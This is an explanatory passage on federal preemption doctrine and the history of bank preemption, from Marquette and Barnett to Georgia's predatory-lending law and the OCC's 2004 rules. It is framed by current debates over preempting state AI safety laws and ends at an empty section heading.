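# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the record of bank preemption

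## How federal law displaces state law, and who supervises American banks

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's law conflicts. From 1978 onward, federal courts, Congress and federal regulators freed national banks, which hold federal charters, from many state limits on lending. Congress narrowed that freedom after the mortgage crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. People now argue over this record in AI policy because several states have put safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, while members of Congress want to displace state AI laws. The House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would do so for three years. Critics of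 preemption cite the banking record as a warning, as The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025) does, while others doubt that preemption had much to do with the crisis.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can displace state law by putting a clause in a statute that bars states from legislating on some subject. Lawyers call this express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court held that this clause barred state officials from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares.

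How much state law such a clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains how courts interpret the common formulas. They read "related to" broadly and "covering" more narrowly. Under the federal railroad safety statute, which uses "covering," a state safety rule survives until a federal regulation "substantially subsumes" its subject.

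Field preemption does not require an express clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. For example, federal law requires noncitizens to carry a registration document, and Arizona made it a state crime to break that rule. The Supreme Court struck down the Arizona provision in 2012 because a state law in an occupied field is preempted even if it fully agrees with federal law. Since the effect is so drastic, the Court has warned judges not to infer field preemption merely because a federal scheme is long and detailed.

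Conflict preemption displaces only state laws that conflict with federal law. In the Supreme Court's hypothetical example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent. Nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state, so the state rule would give way. Such direct conflicts are rare, and more often a company could obey both laws but argues that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. A judge then has to determine what that was. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects this obstacle branch of the doctrine because, he argues, it lets courts strike down state laws over purposes that appear nowhere in the federal text.

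Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. But the Congressional Research Service finds that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in some cases has not mentioned it.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal rule can stop states from requiring less than Congress does, or from requiring more. For example, Congress might order every mortgage lender to give borrowers five days to cancel a new loan when one state already requires ten days and another requires two.

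If Congress writes the five days as a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, the ten-day law remains in force, and a lender who obeys it also satisfies the federal rule. Lenders in the two-day state must now give five days. If Congress instead writes the five days as a federal ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed, the ten-day law no longer applies, and borrowers in that state lose five of their ten days. Lenders in the two-day state must still give five days, as they would under a floor. The choice between a floor and a ceiling therefore matters only in states that wanted more protection than Congress chose.

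Congress could also override both state laws without enacting a cancellation period of its own, which would leave borrowers with whatever their lender chose to offer. The airline statute did roughly this with fares, stopping states from setting them because Congress wanted prices to be set by competition.

Congress and agencies do not always make clear whether a federal rule is a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more. Federal safety regulators once let carmakers choose among airbags and other devices that protect a passenger automatically. A plaintiff sued Honda, arguing that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court treated the rule as a ceiling and held that federal law preempted the claim, because regulators had wanted a mix of devices on the road, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used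 to airbags. In 2011 the Court allowed a lawsuit despite a rule that let carmakers choose between two kinds of rear seat belt, because preserving that choice had not been a significant federal aim.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that federal floors and ceilings differ more than they appear to. Under a floor, state legislatures and courts hearing injury suits continue to act, and their actions can expose a federal standard that was wrong or has become outdated. A ceiling leaves the decision to one institution at one time. If that institution was badly informed, too close to the industry, or slow to revisit its work, nobody else can correct it. Free-market advocates reply that having a single decision-maker is an advantage, because a manufacturer can plan around one known rule. Buzbee's argument is much weaker where a federal regulator keeps its standard current and enforces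 it.

### Two kinds of charter, several supervisors

An American bank can choose a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, or a state charter from a state's banking department. This choice also determines its primary supervisor.

Nobody planned this dual banking system. Congress created the national charter in 1863 and 1864, in part to pay for the Civil War. National banks had to buy government bonds and could then issue a uniform currency against them. The sponsors assumed that all state banks would convert to national charters, and in 1865 Congress put a 10 percent tax on state banknotes to speed up the change. State banks got around the tax by issuing checks, and some state regulators encouraged them to keep their state charters by offering looser rules than the OCC's. State banks have outnumbered national banks since 1895, according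 to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption in the Dual Banking System*, but national banks are far larger on average. The Service's *Banking Law* lists 888 national banks as of December 2017, with just under $11 trillion in assets, and 4,040 state banks, with just over $5 trillion.

A bank can also switch between state and national charters. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, two of the largest state banks at the time, gave up their New York charters for national ones in 2004. A national charter can spare a bank from state rules it dislikes or from an aggressive state regulator, and it makes it simpler to operate in many states. State banks generally pay lower supervisory fees, and some bankers find state regulation less burdensome. The OCC and the states therefore compete for banks. Some observers think this competition keeps regulators responsive, while others call it "competition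 in laxity".

Banks now gain less from switching charters than they once did. Beginning in the 1960s, many states passed laws that let their banks do whatever national banks may do. Since 1991, federal law has barred insured state banks from engaging on their own account in activities closed to national banks, unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees. But preemption under the National Bank Act still gives the national charter some advantages.

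Several agencies share the work of supervision:

| Institution | Who grants the charter | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC |
| State bank inside the Federal Reserve System | State banking department | The state department and the Federal Reserve |
| State bank outside the Federal Reserve System | State banking department | The state department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) |
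| Federal savings association | Office of Thrift Supervision until 2011, then the OCC | The same agency that grants the charter |

The Federal Reserve, the central bank, also regulates the holding companies that own banks, and every national bank must join its system. The FDIC insures deposits at both national and state banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision was a separate Treasury bureau that supervised federally chartered savings associations, or thrifts, which specialize in home loans. Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act.

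A bank with a national charter is still subject to state law, which governs most of its contracts, its property and the way it collects debts. But the National Bank Act largely withholds supervision from the states, reserving to the OCC most of the power to examine a national bank and inspect its books (lawyers call these visitorial powers).

State attorneys general are outside the supervisory system. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, who enforces consumer-protection and other state laws by investigating companies and taking them to court. Bank examiners routinely review a bank's books and can press for changes in private, whereas an attorney general usually investigates because of complaints, suspecting that the bank has broken a particular law, and asks a judge for penalties or repayment for the people it harmed.

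Preemption can prevent a state attorney general from enforcing a state law in two ways. Federal law can displace the statute, leaving nothing to enforce. Or it can leave the statute in place but bar the state from enforcing it against national banks, which must still obey it, though enforcement is then largely up to the OCC. *The Law of Preemption* (2020), from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), refers to both in describing the policy dispute as one over when a federal rule and a federal enforcement agency should supplant "varied state rules and enforcers".

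### Barnett Bank v. Nelson

The leading case on how far state law binds national banks began with a small insurance agency. Barnett Bank of Marion County, a national bank, had a branch in Belleview, Florida, a town of fewer than 5,000 people. In October 1993 it bought a local agency run by Linda Clifford. Four days later the state insurance commissioner ordered her to stop selling almost every kind of insurance. Clifford had a license in good standing, but Florida barred insurance agents from working for most banks. The Department of Justice pointed out in its *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency* (1995) that she would have lost the right to sell even if her customers and their insurers had stayed the same. Florida made an exception for small-town banks, but only those that did not belong to a holding company, and Barnett belonged to one. Yet a federal statute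 of 1916 provided that national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people "may" act as insurance agents.

Two lower courts sided with Florida. They relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which shields state insurance laws from federal statutes unless the statute "specifically relates" to insurance. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Barnett Bank of Marion County v. Nelson* (1996). It held that a statute about banks selling insurance specifically relates to insurance, so the ordinary rules of preemption applied.

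Under those rules Florida had a reasonable argument. Barnett could have obeyed both laws by selling no insurance, so compliance was not impossible as in the avocado example. Florida contended that the word "may" removed only the federal obstacle to selling insurance and left states free to keep theirs. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, answered that Congress had made banks' power to open branches depend on state permission but had not done so for selling insurance. He added that the statute granted "powers", and that courts had long read such grants to national banks as "ordinarily pre-empting, contrary state law". That is nearly the opposite of the presumption that sometimes protects the states. The Court held that Florida's ban was an obstacle to what Congress had authorized and was therefore preempted. The Los Angeles Times' *Banks Win Costly Fight Over Insurance Sales* reported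 at the time that the decision could affect similar restrictions in at least 15 states.

But Breyer wrote that states may still regulate national banks so long as their laws do not "prevent or significantly interfere with" a bank's exercise of its powers. Congress later put this rule, known as the Barnett standard, into the Dodd-Frank Act.

The most important word in the standard is "significantly". Any state rule on fees, disclosures or loan terms interferes with lending a little. If that were enough, national banks would escape nearly every state law aimed at banking, but if judges require serious interference, many consumer laws survive. Breyer offered no way to measure interference and pointed to older cases, which are hard to draw a measure from. In one, *Franklin National Bank v. New York* (1954), the Court struck down a state law that forbade most banks to use the word "savings" in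 their advertising, although national banks could still take savings deposits and advertise them using other words. The standard sounds demanding, but Breyer called that case "quite similar" to Florida's outright ban, even though New York's restriction was fairly mild.

Two cases on forgotten bank accounts show how fine the distinctions can get. A California law let the state take deposits left unclaimed for more than 20 years, without proof that the owners had abandoned them. In 1923 the Court held that federal law preempted the statute, because customers might hesitate to put money in a bank on those terms. In 1944 the Court let stand a Kentucky law that also allowed the state to take deposits but required proof of abandonment.

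Lower courts have often required little interference with a national bank's powers before finding a state law preempted. One federal appeals court wrote that the level of interference needed "is not very high", and another held that Texas could not stop national banks from charging a fee to cash certain checks. But an appeals court allowed fraud claims in *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo*, where customers accused the bank of misleading them about the order in which it posted their debit-card purchases, which affected their overdraft fees. The bank argued that the claims necessarily touched on its power to offer checking accounts. The court replied, according to the Congressional Research Service, that such a standard "would swallow all laws".

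In 2024, the Supreme Court returned to the standard in *Cantero v. Bank of America*. It acknowledged that *Barnett* had drawn no bright line and told judges to make "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" by comparing each state law with those in the older cases. A state legislator who drafts a lending law today therefore cannot be sure that it will bind the national banks in her state, because a judge could find it closer to New York's ban on a word than to Kentucky's claim on abandoned accounts.

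## Interest-rate limits after 1978

Under the Barnett standard, preemption depends on how much a state law interferes with a national bank. Interest rates follow a simpler rule, which Congress wrote into the National Bank Act in 1864. Section 85 lets a national bank charge the rate allowed in the state "where the bank is located". This wording caused little trouble while most people borrowed from a bank near home. But in the late 1960s, banks began sending credit cards to people in other states, and courts had to decide which state's rate applied.

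### Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha

The First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska, was recruiting customers in Minnesota for BankAmericard, the card now called Visa. Both states had usury laws, which cap the interest a lender may charge. Nebraska allowed 18 percent a year on the first $999.99 of a card balance and 12 percent on the rest. Minnesota allowed only 12 percent but let banks charge an annual fee of up to $15. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis could not make a profit on cards at 12 percent, so it introduced a $10 fee. According to *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991* (2015), 40 percent of Marquette's cardholders then left. Marquette sued to stop the Omaha bank from soliciting Minnesotans until its cards complied with Minnesota's cap.

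Marquette was losing customers to an Omaha bank that charged 18 percent interest, compared with Marquette's 12 percent, but Marquette also charged a $10 fee and the Omaha bank did not. For a customer who carried a balance of $100 for a year, Marquette's card cost $22, including the fee, and the Omaha card cost $18. With a balance of $500, Marquette's card cost $70 and the Omaha card $90. The Omaha card was cheaper for anyone whose balance stayed below about $167, and it was free for people who paid in full every month.

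Minnesota argued that a bank's card program is "located" in Minnesota if the bank systematically solicits Minnesotans to use its card with Minnesota merchants. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978). Justice William Brennan wrote that a national bank is located in the state named in its organization certificate. The Omaha bank had no branches in Minnesota, and it approved its customers, issued its cards and collected its payments in Omaha. Minnesotans had always been free to travel to Nebraska and borrow there, and now they could borrow by mail. Brennan also worried that if a bank's location moved with each purchase, as when a Minnesotan used the card in New York or ordered goods from Michigan, no bank could know which state's interest-rate cap it had to obey.

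Minnesota also warned that this reading would make state usury laws much less effective. Brennan accepted that it might, but he considered this effect "implicit in the structure of the National Bank Act" and told the states to take their complaint to Congress.

The vote was unanimous, but several justices seem to have leaned toward Minnesota at first. Justice Harry Blackmun drafted a dissent in May 1978 arguing that Congress had meant section 85 to prevent discrimination against national banks, and that the Omaha bank's reading made it "a sword for discrimination in favor of out-of-state national banks". The law professor Robert Lawless (2008) made the same complaint to the Senate. The complaint is plausible as history, since Congress passed the Act when it had reason to fear hostile state legislatures. But section 85 refers to the bank's location and does not mention the borrower's.

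Lawyers call the practice that *Marquette* allowed "exporting" a rate. If Minnesota lowered its cap from 12 to 10 percent to protect its residents further, a Minneapolis bank that lent a family $500 for a year could earn only $50 in interest, down from $60. The Omaha bank could still collect $90 from the family next door. If Nebraska then abolished its own cap and the Omaha bank raised its rate to 22 percent, the neighbors would owe $110 in interest. Minnesota's legislators could do nothing about it, because their cap restrains only lenders based in Minnesota.

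### South Dakota, Delaware and the other states

Few people outside the Midwest noticed *Marquette* at the time. It became important because Citibank, in New York, was losing a lot of money on credit cards. In 1977 the bank had mailed Visa offers across the country, and it soon had 5.8 million cards outstanding. New York capped the bank's rates at 12 to 18 percent, depending on the balance, and a court had ruled Citibank's monthly service fee illegal.

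In June 1978, according to Visa, the average card issuer took in 19 percent of its outstanding balances in interest and fees. It spent 7.7 percent on processing, 1.7 percent on fraud and bad debts, and 7 percent on borrowing the money it lent, which left a margin of 2.6 percent. A rise of three percentage points in borrowing costs was enough to turn that margin into a loss. Citibank's cost of funds rose from 6.2 percent in 1977 to 9 percent in 1978, and in October 1979 the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation sent interest rates far higher.

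New York's legislature would not lift the cap, so Citibank looked for another state. Federal law let it open a bank in another state only if that state invited it. Its lawyers searched for states with caps of at least 22 percent and legislatures still in session, and found only Missouri and South Dakota. Missouri's bankers, angry that Citibank had mailed cards to their customers, blocked the move there.

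South Dakota lifted its interest-rate cap for regulated lenders in January 1980, before Citibank approached the governor. Local bankers had asked for the change because they could no longer lend profitably under the old limit. So the first state to act was trying to revive its own economy, and *Marquette* had little to do with it. Citibank then promised the state jobs in return for entry. In March 1980 the legislature voted 97 to 3 to let it in, on condition that its single office not draw customers away from local banks. Citibank's new national bank in Sioux Falls could charge cardholders in every state any interest rate they would accept.

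Delaware passed a nearly identical law within a year, openly competing for the same kind of jobs. Other states then had little reason to keep their caps, which no longer protected residents from an issuer in Sioux Falls, put local banks at a disadvantage, and gave large banks a reason to leave. Forty-four states had loosened or lifted their limits by 1983, and *Credit Cards and Retail Firms* (Hall 2024) counts 14 that had removed them altogether. Iowa, which had fought the Omaha bank in its own courts, abolished its rate limit on bank cards in 1984, and its governor wrote to an out-of-state bank to advertise the change.

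High inflation would have pushed many states to raise their caps anyway, so *Marquette* does not explain all 44 changes, but it does help explain where the industry went. By 2003, almost three-quarters of the country's credit card loans came from states with 4 percent of its population. In *Marquette* itself, the Minnesota branch of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, had raised the problem that Minnesota's consumers have no voice in other states' legislatures.

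### Late fees as interest

*Marquette* concerned the percentage rate on a balance, but card issuers also charge fees. In 1992 a California cardholder named Smiley brought a class action against Citibank's South Dakota bank over its late fees. On one of her cards, Citibank charged $15 for each month in which her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. South Dakota allowed the fee, but Smiley argued that it was unconscionable under California law. Section 85 protected Citibank only if a late fee counted as "interest".

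In February 1996, while the case was moving through the courts, the OCC issued a rule that defined interest to include any payment that compensates a lender for extending credit or for a borrower's default. The definition covered late fees, annual fees, cash-advance fees and charges for exceeding a credit limit, but ordinarily not appraisal fees or the cost of preparing documents.

In *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the bank. Courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. Smiley objected that the OCC had waited more than a century to define "interest" and had done so because of lawsuits like hers. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that neither point mattered because the agency had issued a formal rule after taking public comments.

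Smiley's stronger argument was that judges should not defer to an agency when the result would override state law. Scalia replied that everyone already agreed section 85 overrides state law, and that the only dispute was over the meaning of one of its words. The distinction is logically sound, but it gave the OCC a good deal of power. By defining that word, the agency took a whole category of charges away from 49 legislatures and left it to the bank's home state. The states were divided, with twenty-two supporting Smiley and fourteen, including South Dakota and Delaware, supporting Citibank.

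Fees rose from about 16 percent of card issuers' revenue in 1990 to almost 32 percent in 2003, according to *Preemption and Regulatory Reform* (2009), a white paper from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes broad preemption. The group blames preemption for the increase. But the figures cannot isolate the effect of *Smiley* because they start six years before the ruling, although a federal appeals court had already endorsed the banks' reading in 1992.

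### The statutes of 1980 and 1982

*Marquette* gave national banks an advantage over other lenders. Congress responded with the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980, which gave federally insured state banks the same right to charge their home state's rate to borrowers elsewhere, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Insured savings associations and credit unions got a similar right. The legal scholars Arnold and Rohner described the aim as a more "level playing field" among lenders.

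The same act went further on mortgages than rate export did. For most lenders, it removed state interest caps on first mortgages, including those of the lender's own state. It also overrode state limits on "points", upfront charges calculated as a percentage of the loan. States had three years to opt out. The National Consumer Law Center counts 15 that did, some only in part.

The Alternative Mortgage Transaction Parity Act of 1982 extended preemption from the price of a mortgage to its design. It covered "alternative" mortgages, which depart from a fixed rate and a fixed schedule of payments. States could no longer restrict variable rates, balloon payments (a large sum due at the end), or negative amortization on these loans. In negative amortization, the monthly payment does not cover the interest, so the debt grows. If a borrower owes $100,000 at 12 percent and pays $900 a month, the first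 month's interest is $1,000 and her debt rises to $100,100.

This act also applied to nonbank lenders, including mortgage companies that had no federal charter and no federal bank examiner. Lawmakers wanted to keep home loans available when interest rates were in double digits, and adjustable rates reduce a lender's risk when its own costs rise. But the act stayed in force long after inflation fell, and the same loan terms spread widely during the mortgage boom of the 2000s.

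Neither Congress nor the OCC replaced the state limits with a general federal one. Federal credit unions had a federal cap of 18 percent, but a credit card bank in South Dakota had no cap. *Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Congress set its first nationwide usury limit in 2007, a 36 percent cap that covered only loans to military personnel. The Dodd-Frank Act later left rate export in place.

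### Evidence on caps, debt and prices

After the caps fell, revolving consumer debt, most of which is card debt, doubled between 1980 and 1985 and had doubled three more times by 2005. The congressional report *One Million Personal Bankruptcies A Year* puts personal bankruptcies at 1.35 million in 1997, more than triple the number in the early 1980s, although unemployment had been falling for much of that time.

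The two are plausibly linked. A bank that can charge 22 percent can lend to people who are more likely to default and still make money. At 12 percent, it would have to turn them away. The Boston Fed's *Has Widespread Use of Credit Cards Contributed to the Increase in Personal Bankruptcy?* offers some support. Banks with higher rates and fees had more customers who fell behind on their payments, but they did not write off larger losses, and their net revenues were higher than those of other issuers.

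It is much harder to establish whether card debt caused the bankruptcies. The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy and Credit Card Debt* (1998) found no sign in the aggregate data that card debt had caused a major shift in households' finances, and noted that nobody had statistics on the overall finances of people filing for bankruptcy. National totals are also a poor test because so much else changed after 1978.

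A better test compares states that had strict caps before *Marquette* with states that had loose ones, since the ruling changed more in the strict states. Hall used this comparison to study shops, many of which had been lending to their own customers through store accounts. Where the ruling brought in more bank cards, shops' lending fell by about 20 percent, and the net number of new clothing stores rose by about 4 percent. He estimates that retail prices fell by roughly two-thirds of 1 percent, mostly because banks could lend more cheaply than shops. The method assumes that strict and loose states would otherwise have developed alike. The results cover only shops, so they don't show whether households got into financial trouble after receiving cards. They do show that some bank card lending replaced store credit.

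State caps may have kept some card rates high. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, studied card issuers in the 1980s, most of which still faced a cap in their home state. If the cap is 18 percent and competition would bring rates down to 15, each bank can charge 18 and expect its rivals to do the same without discussing it, because the law has given them an obvious number to settle on. Well over half of the issuers charged exactly their state's maximum. A bank with high costs would also charge the maximum, so the two economists built a model to separate banks that the cap was holding down from banks that were using it to coordinate. They found that such coordination was common in the early 1980s and had become harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national. In their working paper of the same title, they add that coordination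 was more likely where a few banks dominated a state and less likely where the cap was high.

This finding is compatible with Citibank's losses in 1980. An 18 percent cap hurts lenders badly when they pay 15 percent for funds, but it gives them a convenient rate to aim for when they pay 8 percent.

Newer evidence shows who loses access to credit under a cap. Chakrabarti and colleagues followed borrowers in Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which between 2016 and 2022 capped rates at 36 percent for payday lenders and similar firms. People in the lowest tenth of credit scores saw their debts fall by about 17 percent compared with similar people in states without caps, but they fell behind on payments as often as before. People with somewhat better scores borrowed more. These caps were at least twice as high as the old limits on cards, and they covered lenders whose customers had few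 other options, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary cardholder in 1978. All three states exempted banks, so although South Dakota has a cap again, it does not cover the card issuers in Sioux Falls.

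## The 2004 preemption rules and the Georgia Fair Lending Act

After Congress displaced many state limits on mortgages in 1980 and 1982, lenders could profitably offer home loans at higher prices to people with poor credit. Bagley (2004), in *The Unwarranted Regulatory Preemption of Predatory Lending Laws*, reports that this subprime lending grew from $34 billion in 1994 to $213 billion in 2002. Many borrowers could not have gotten a mortgage from an ordinary lender. But the market also attracted lenders who made their money from large fees, often paid by elderly or poor homeowners who did not understand what they were signing.

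One common abuse was "flipping", in which a lender persuades a homeowner to refinance repeatedly and adds a fee to the debt each time. A homeowner who owes $80,000 and refinances three times, with a 5 percent fee each time, would owe $92,610 without having received any cash.

Congress had passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act in 1994 to curb some of these practices. The act restricted prepayment penalties and certain other terms, but only on loans with a very high interest rate or unusually large fees, so lenders could avoid the restrictions by staying just below those thresholds.

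North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory lending in 1999. It prohibited flipping, barred lenders from adding lump-sum credit insurance premiums to the debt, and required borrowers to see a counselor before taking out a high-cost loan. Georgia followed in 2002, and New York, New Jersey and Kentucky soon did too. Most states kept the federal design, in which a loan's rate or fees trigger extra rules, but varied the triggers. Several cities also passed ordinances, but lenders eventually defeated those of Toledo, Cleveland, Oakland and New York in court, according to *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (McCoy and Engel, 2012).

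### Georgia and the rating agencies

The Georgia Fair Lending Act took effect in October 2002. Legislators based it partly on a model law from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. According to the American Land Title Association's *Georgia lending law now toothless* (2003), Georgia chose the toughest version.

The act sorted mortgages into three classes by their interest rate and fees. For every "home loan", it capped late fees and prohibited lenders from adding credit insurance to the debt. A lender also could not use a "covered home loan" to refinance a mortgage less than five years old unless the new loan gave the borrower a "tangible net benefit". The act restricted "high-cost home loans" the most, banning balloon payments, negative amortization and higher interest after a default, limiting prepayment penalties, and requiring counseling. The lender also needed reasonable grounds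 to believe that the borrower could afford the payments.

The most controversial provision made buyers of a loan liable for what the original lender had done. Most subprime lenders sold their loans to banks or other firms, which pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors shares in the payments. Ordinarily, someone who buys a loan in good faith is safe from most of the borrower's complaints against the original lender. This protection makes loans easy to sell, but a cheated borrower may have nobody to sue, because the broker who sold her the loan has little money. She still owes the full debt to the new owner. Georgia's act let her bring her claims against that owner. Buyers who face such claims have a reason to refuse abusive loans, which makes it harder for dishonest brokers to sell them.

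Federal law already made buyers of the most expensive loans liable, but only up to roughly the value of the loan. Georgia set no limit, and a borrower could recover her losses, twice the interest she had paid, attorney's fees and punitive damages.

This was a serious problem for credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely investors are to get their money back. If an agency expects 30 borrowers to default in a pool of 1,000 mortgages of $100,000 each, and the pool to recover half of what they owe, it expects a loss of $1.5 million. The seller can set aside a reserve to cover that loss. But no reserve is sure to cover punitive damages, because a jury can award any amount. Standard & Poor's concluded that investors could not be protected "either through credit enhancement or legal structure", as the American Land Title Association's *S&P to reject some Georgia loans* (2003) reported.

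In mid-January 2003 Standard & Poor's announced that from February 1 it would no longer rate securities that contained loans covered by the act. Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, took similar steps within weeks. Without a rating, the securities were very hard to sell. By the end of January at least 26 lenders had left the state, according to AccessWDUN's *Second bond rating agency balks at Georgia's predatory lending law* (2003), a local news report. The Center for Public Integrity's *S&P not shy about using its clout politically* (2011) notes that dozens of lenders had announced they were leaving before Standard & Poor's took a public position, so the rating agencies did not start the departures.

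The act may not have exposed investors as widely as Standard & Poor's feared. The rating agency thought buyers of loans in all three classes could be liable. The OCC, which had no sympathy for the act, later described this liability as applying only to high-cost loans. Even on that narrower reading, a firm putting together a pool had to be sure that it contained no high-cost loans.

Governor Sonny Perdue promised new legislation within days of the announcement, and Standard & Poor's published changes that would satisfy it, such as exempting the trusts that hold pooled loans. On March 7, 2003, Georgia amended the act. The amendment abolished the "covered" class, capped the liability of buyers, and gave them a defense if they had checked their purchases carefully, but it kept the restrictions on high-cost loans. Standard & Poor's resumed rating new Georgia loans. National Mortgage News' *S&P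 Won't Rate Interim Georgia Loans* reported that the agency still would not rate loans made in the five months before the amendment, because the change was not retroactive.

Other states learned from Georgia's experience. In September 2003 Moody's agreed to rate loans covered by New Jersey's new law, and the New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's *Moody's will rate loans subject to New Jersey's predatory lending law* (2003) contrasted the state's approach with Georgia's. The rating agencies had objected mainly to unlimited liability for investors, which a state could remove without giving up its limits on loan terms. But they remained wary of high-cost loans and vague rules. Moody's warned that a lender might be unable to prove that a loan gave the borrower a "tangible net benefit".

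### Thrift preemption and National City's petition

In 1996 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised federal thrifts, issued rules declaring that federal law occupied the whole field of thrift lending. McCoy and Engel write that the rules mattered little at first, because few states had laws on predatory lending and the agency did not use preemption to shield thrifts from regulation. They say this changed in 2001, when the Bush administration began using the rules to block state laws. On January 21, 2003, days after Standard & Poor's announcement, the agency declared that most of the Georgia act did not apply to federal thrifts. The law firm WilmerHale (2003) noted that the agency's opinion did not address the liability of loan buyers, the issue that had upset the market.

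National City, an Ohio banking group, then asked the OCC for similar treatment. It filed on behalf of two national banks and two of their subsidiaries, one of which, First Franklin, specialized in subprime mortgages. In its petition, printed in the Federal Register (2003), National City conceded that a state might have good reason to regulate lenders that nobody else supervised, but argued that this reason did not apply to national banks because OCC examiners already supervised them. It also argued that Congress had left no room for state restrictions when it let national banks make real estate loans subject to "such restrictions and requirements" as the OCC might impose.

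Georgia amended its act while the petition was pending, and several people told the OCC that the request was now moot. Perdue, who had just signed the amendment, opposed preemption. On July 30, 2003, the OCC nevertheless ordered that the act did not apply to any national bank or national bank subsidiary making real estate loans in Georgia.

In its order, printed in the Federal Register (2003), the OCC reviewed the act provision by provision. OCC rules already displaced state laws on five subjects, including the "schedule for the repayment of principal and interest". Georgia's bans on balloon payments and negative amortization plainly belonged under this heading, and the OCC put them there. It also included the cap on late fees, reasoning that such a cap limits what a bank and its customer can agree about missing the schedule. That reasoning seems to cover almost any mortgage term. The counseling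 requirement, the ban on flipping and the test of ability to repay fit none of the five subjects, so the OCC displaced them on the ground that a state may not place conditions on a power that Congress has granted.

Georgia's interest limits were preempted less directly. A national bank may charge as much interest as the most favored lender in its home state. Georgia's March amendment had included a parity clause, which exempted any type of state institution whose federal counterpart was exempt. When the Office of Thrift Supervision exempted federal thrifts from the act, the clause exempted Georgia's state-chartered thrifts too. Those thrifts became the most favored lenders in the state, so the OCC concluded that national banks in Georgia could also ignore the act's interest limits.

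The parity clause then exempted state banks from the act. On August 5, Georgia's banking commissioner told them that it had not applied to them since March 7 (Sorrell, 2003, *Effect of Preemption of Georgia Fair Lending Act by the OCC*). Ten months after the act took effect, it mainly covered independent mortgage companies and brokers. Georgia was largely responsible for this, since its legislators had apparently preferred to exempt local banks rather than leave them at a disadvantage. But it shows how a federal order about national banks could exempt other kinds of lenders from a state's law.

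### The January 2004 rules

On January 7, 2004, the OCC extended its Georgia preemption decision to every state. *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004) replaced the OCC's list of five subjects on which state mortgage law was preempted with a list of fourteen, and kept a shorter list of state laws that still applied. It included similar lists for deposits and for other loans. A companion rule issued the same day addressed who could supervise national banks.

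| Effect on national banks' mortgage lending | Subjects of state law |
|---|---|
| Displaced | Licensing and registration; size of the loan relative to the property's value; repayment schedules, balances and other terms of credit; interest rates; escrow accounts; disclosure and advertising; use of credit reports; origination, servicing and sale of mortgages |
| Still applied, if the effect on lending was only incidental | Contracts; torts; crimes; homestead rights; the right to collect debts; transfer of property; taxation; zoning |

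The OCC said its lists were not complete. Its rules also preempted any other state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's ability to "fully exercise" its powers. The Barnett standard preempts state laws that would "prevent or significantly interfere with" the exercise of those powers.

Under Georgia's counseling requirement, a bank must wait for a counselor's certificate before it lends. That is a condition on lending, so the requirement fails the OCC's test. The OCC's wording made it unnecessary to consider how long the counseling takes, what it costs, or how many borrowers give up, though whether the requirement significantly interferes with lending depends on all three.

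The OCC insisted that it had not changed the law. It pointed out that *Barnett* itself quotes several phrases from older cases, including "hamper" and "interfere with, or impair", and that the Supreme Court said in 1941 that no single formula could decide every preemption case. The OCC took "obstruct", "impair" and "condition" from such cases.

Cayne and Perkins defended this reading in *National Bank Act Preemption*. Both lawyers had litigated for preemption, and Cayne had once worked at the OCC. They argued that *Barnett* creates a presumption in favor of preemption, because the Court wrote that powers granted to national banks ordinarily override contrary state law. The older New York case on the word "savings" gives them some support. But the Court used "significantly" both times it stated the rule in its own words in *Barnett*, and the OCC's rule omitted that word.

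The list of surviving laws raises the same problem. The OCC's August 2003 proposal would have let those laws apply so long as they did not "significantly affect" real estate lending. The final rules let them apply only if their effect was incidental. A state law whose effect on lending was more than incidental but less than significant would survive under *Barnett* but be preempted under the OCC's rules.

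Many banks urged the OCC to claim field preemption, as the thrift supervisor had. The OCC declined, saying the label was "largely immaterial". That was probably right in practice. The OCC described its list of displaced laws as substantially identical to the thrift list, so on mortgage terms national banks got almost everything that field preemption would have given them.

### What the OCC put in place of the state laws

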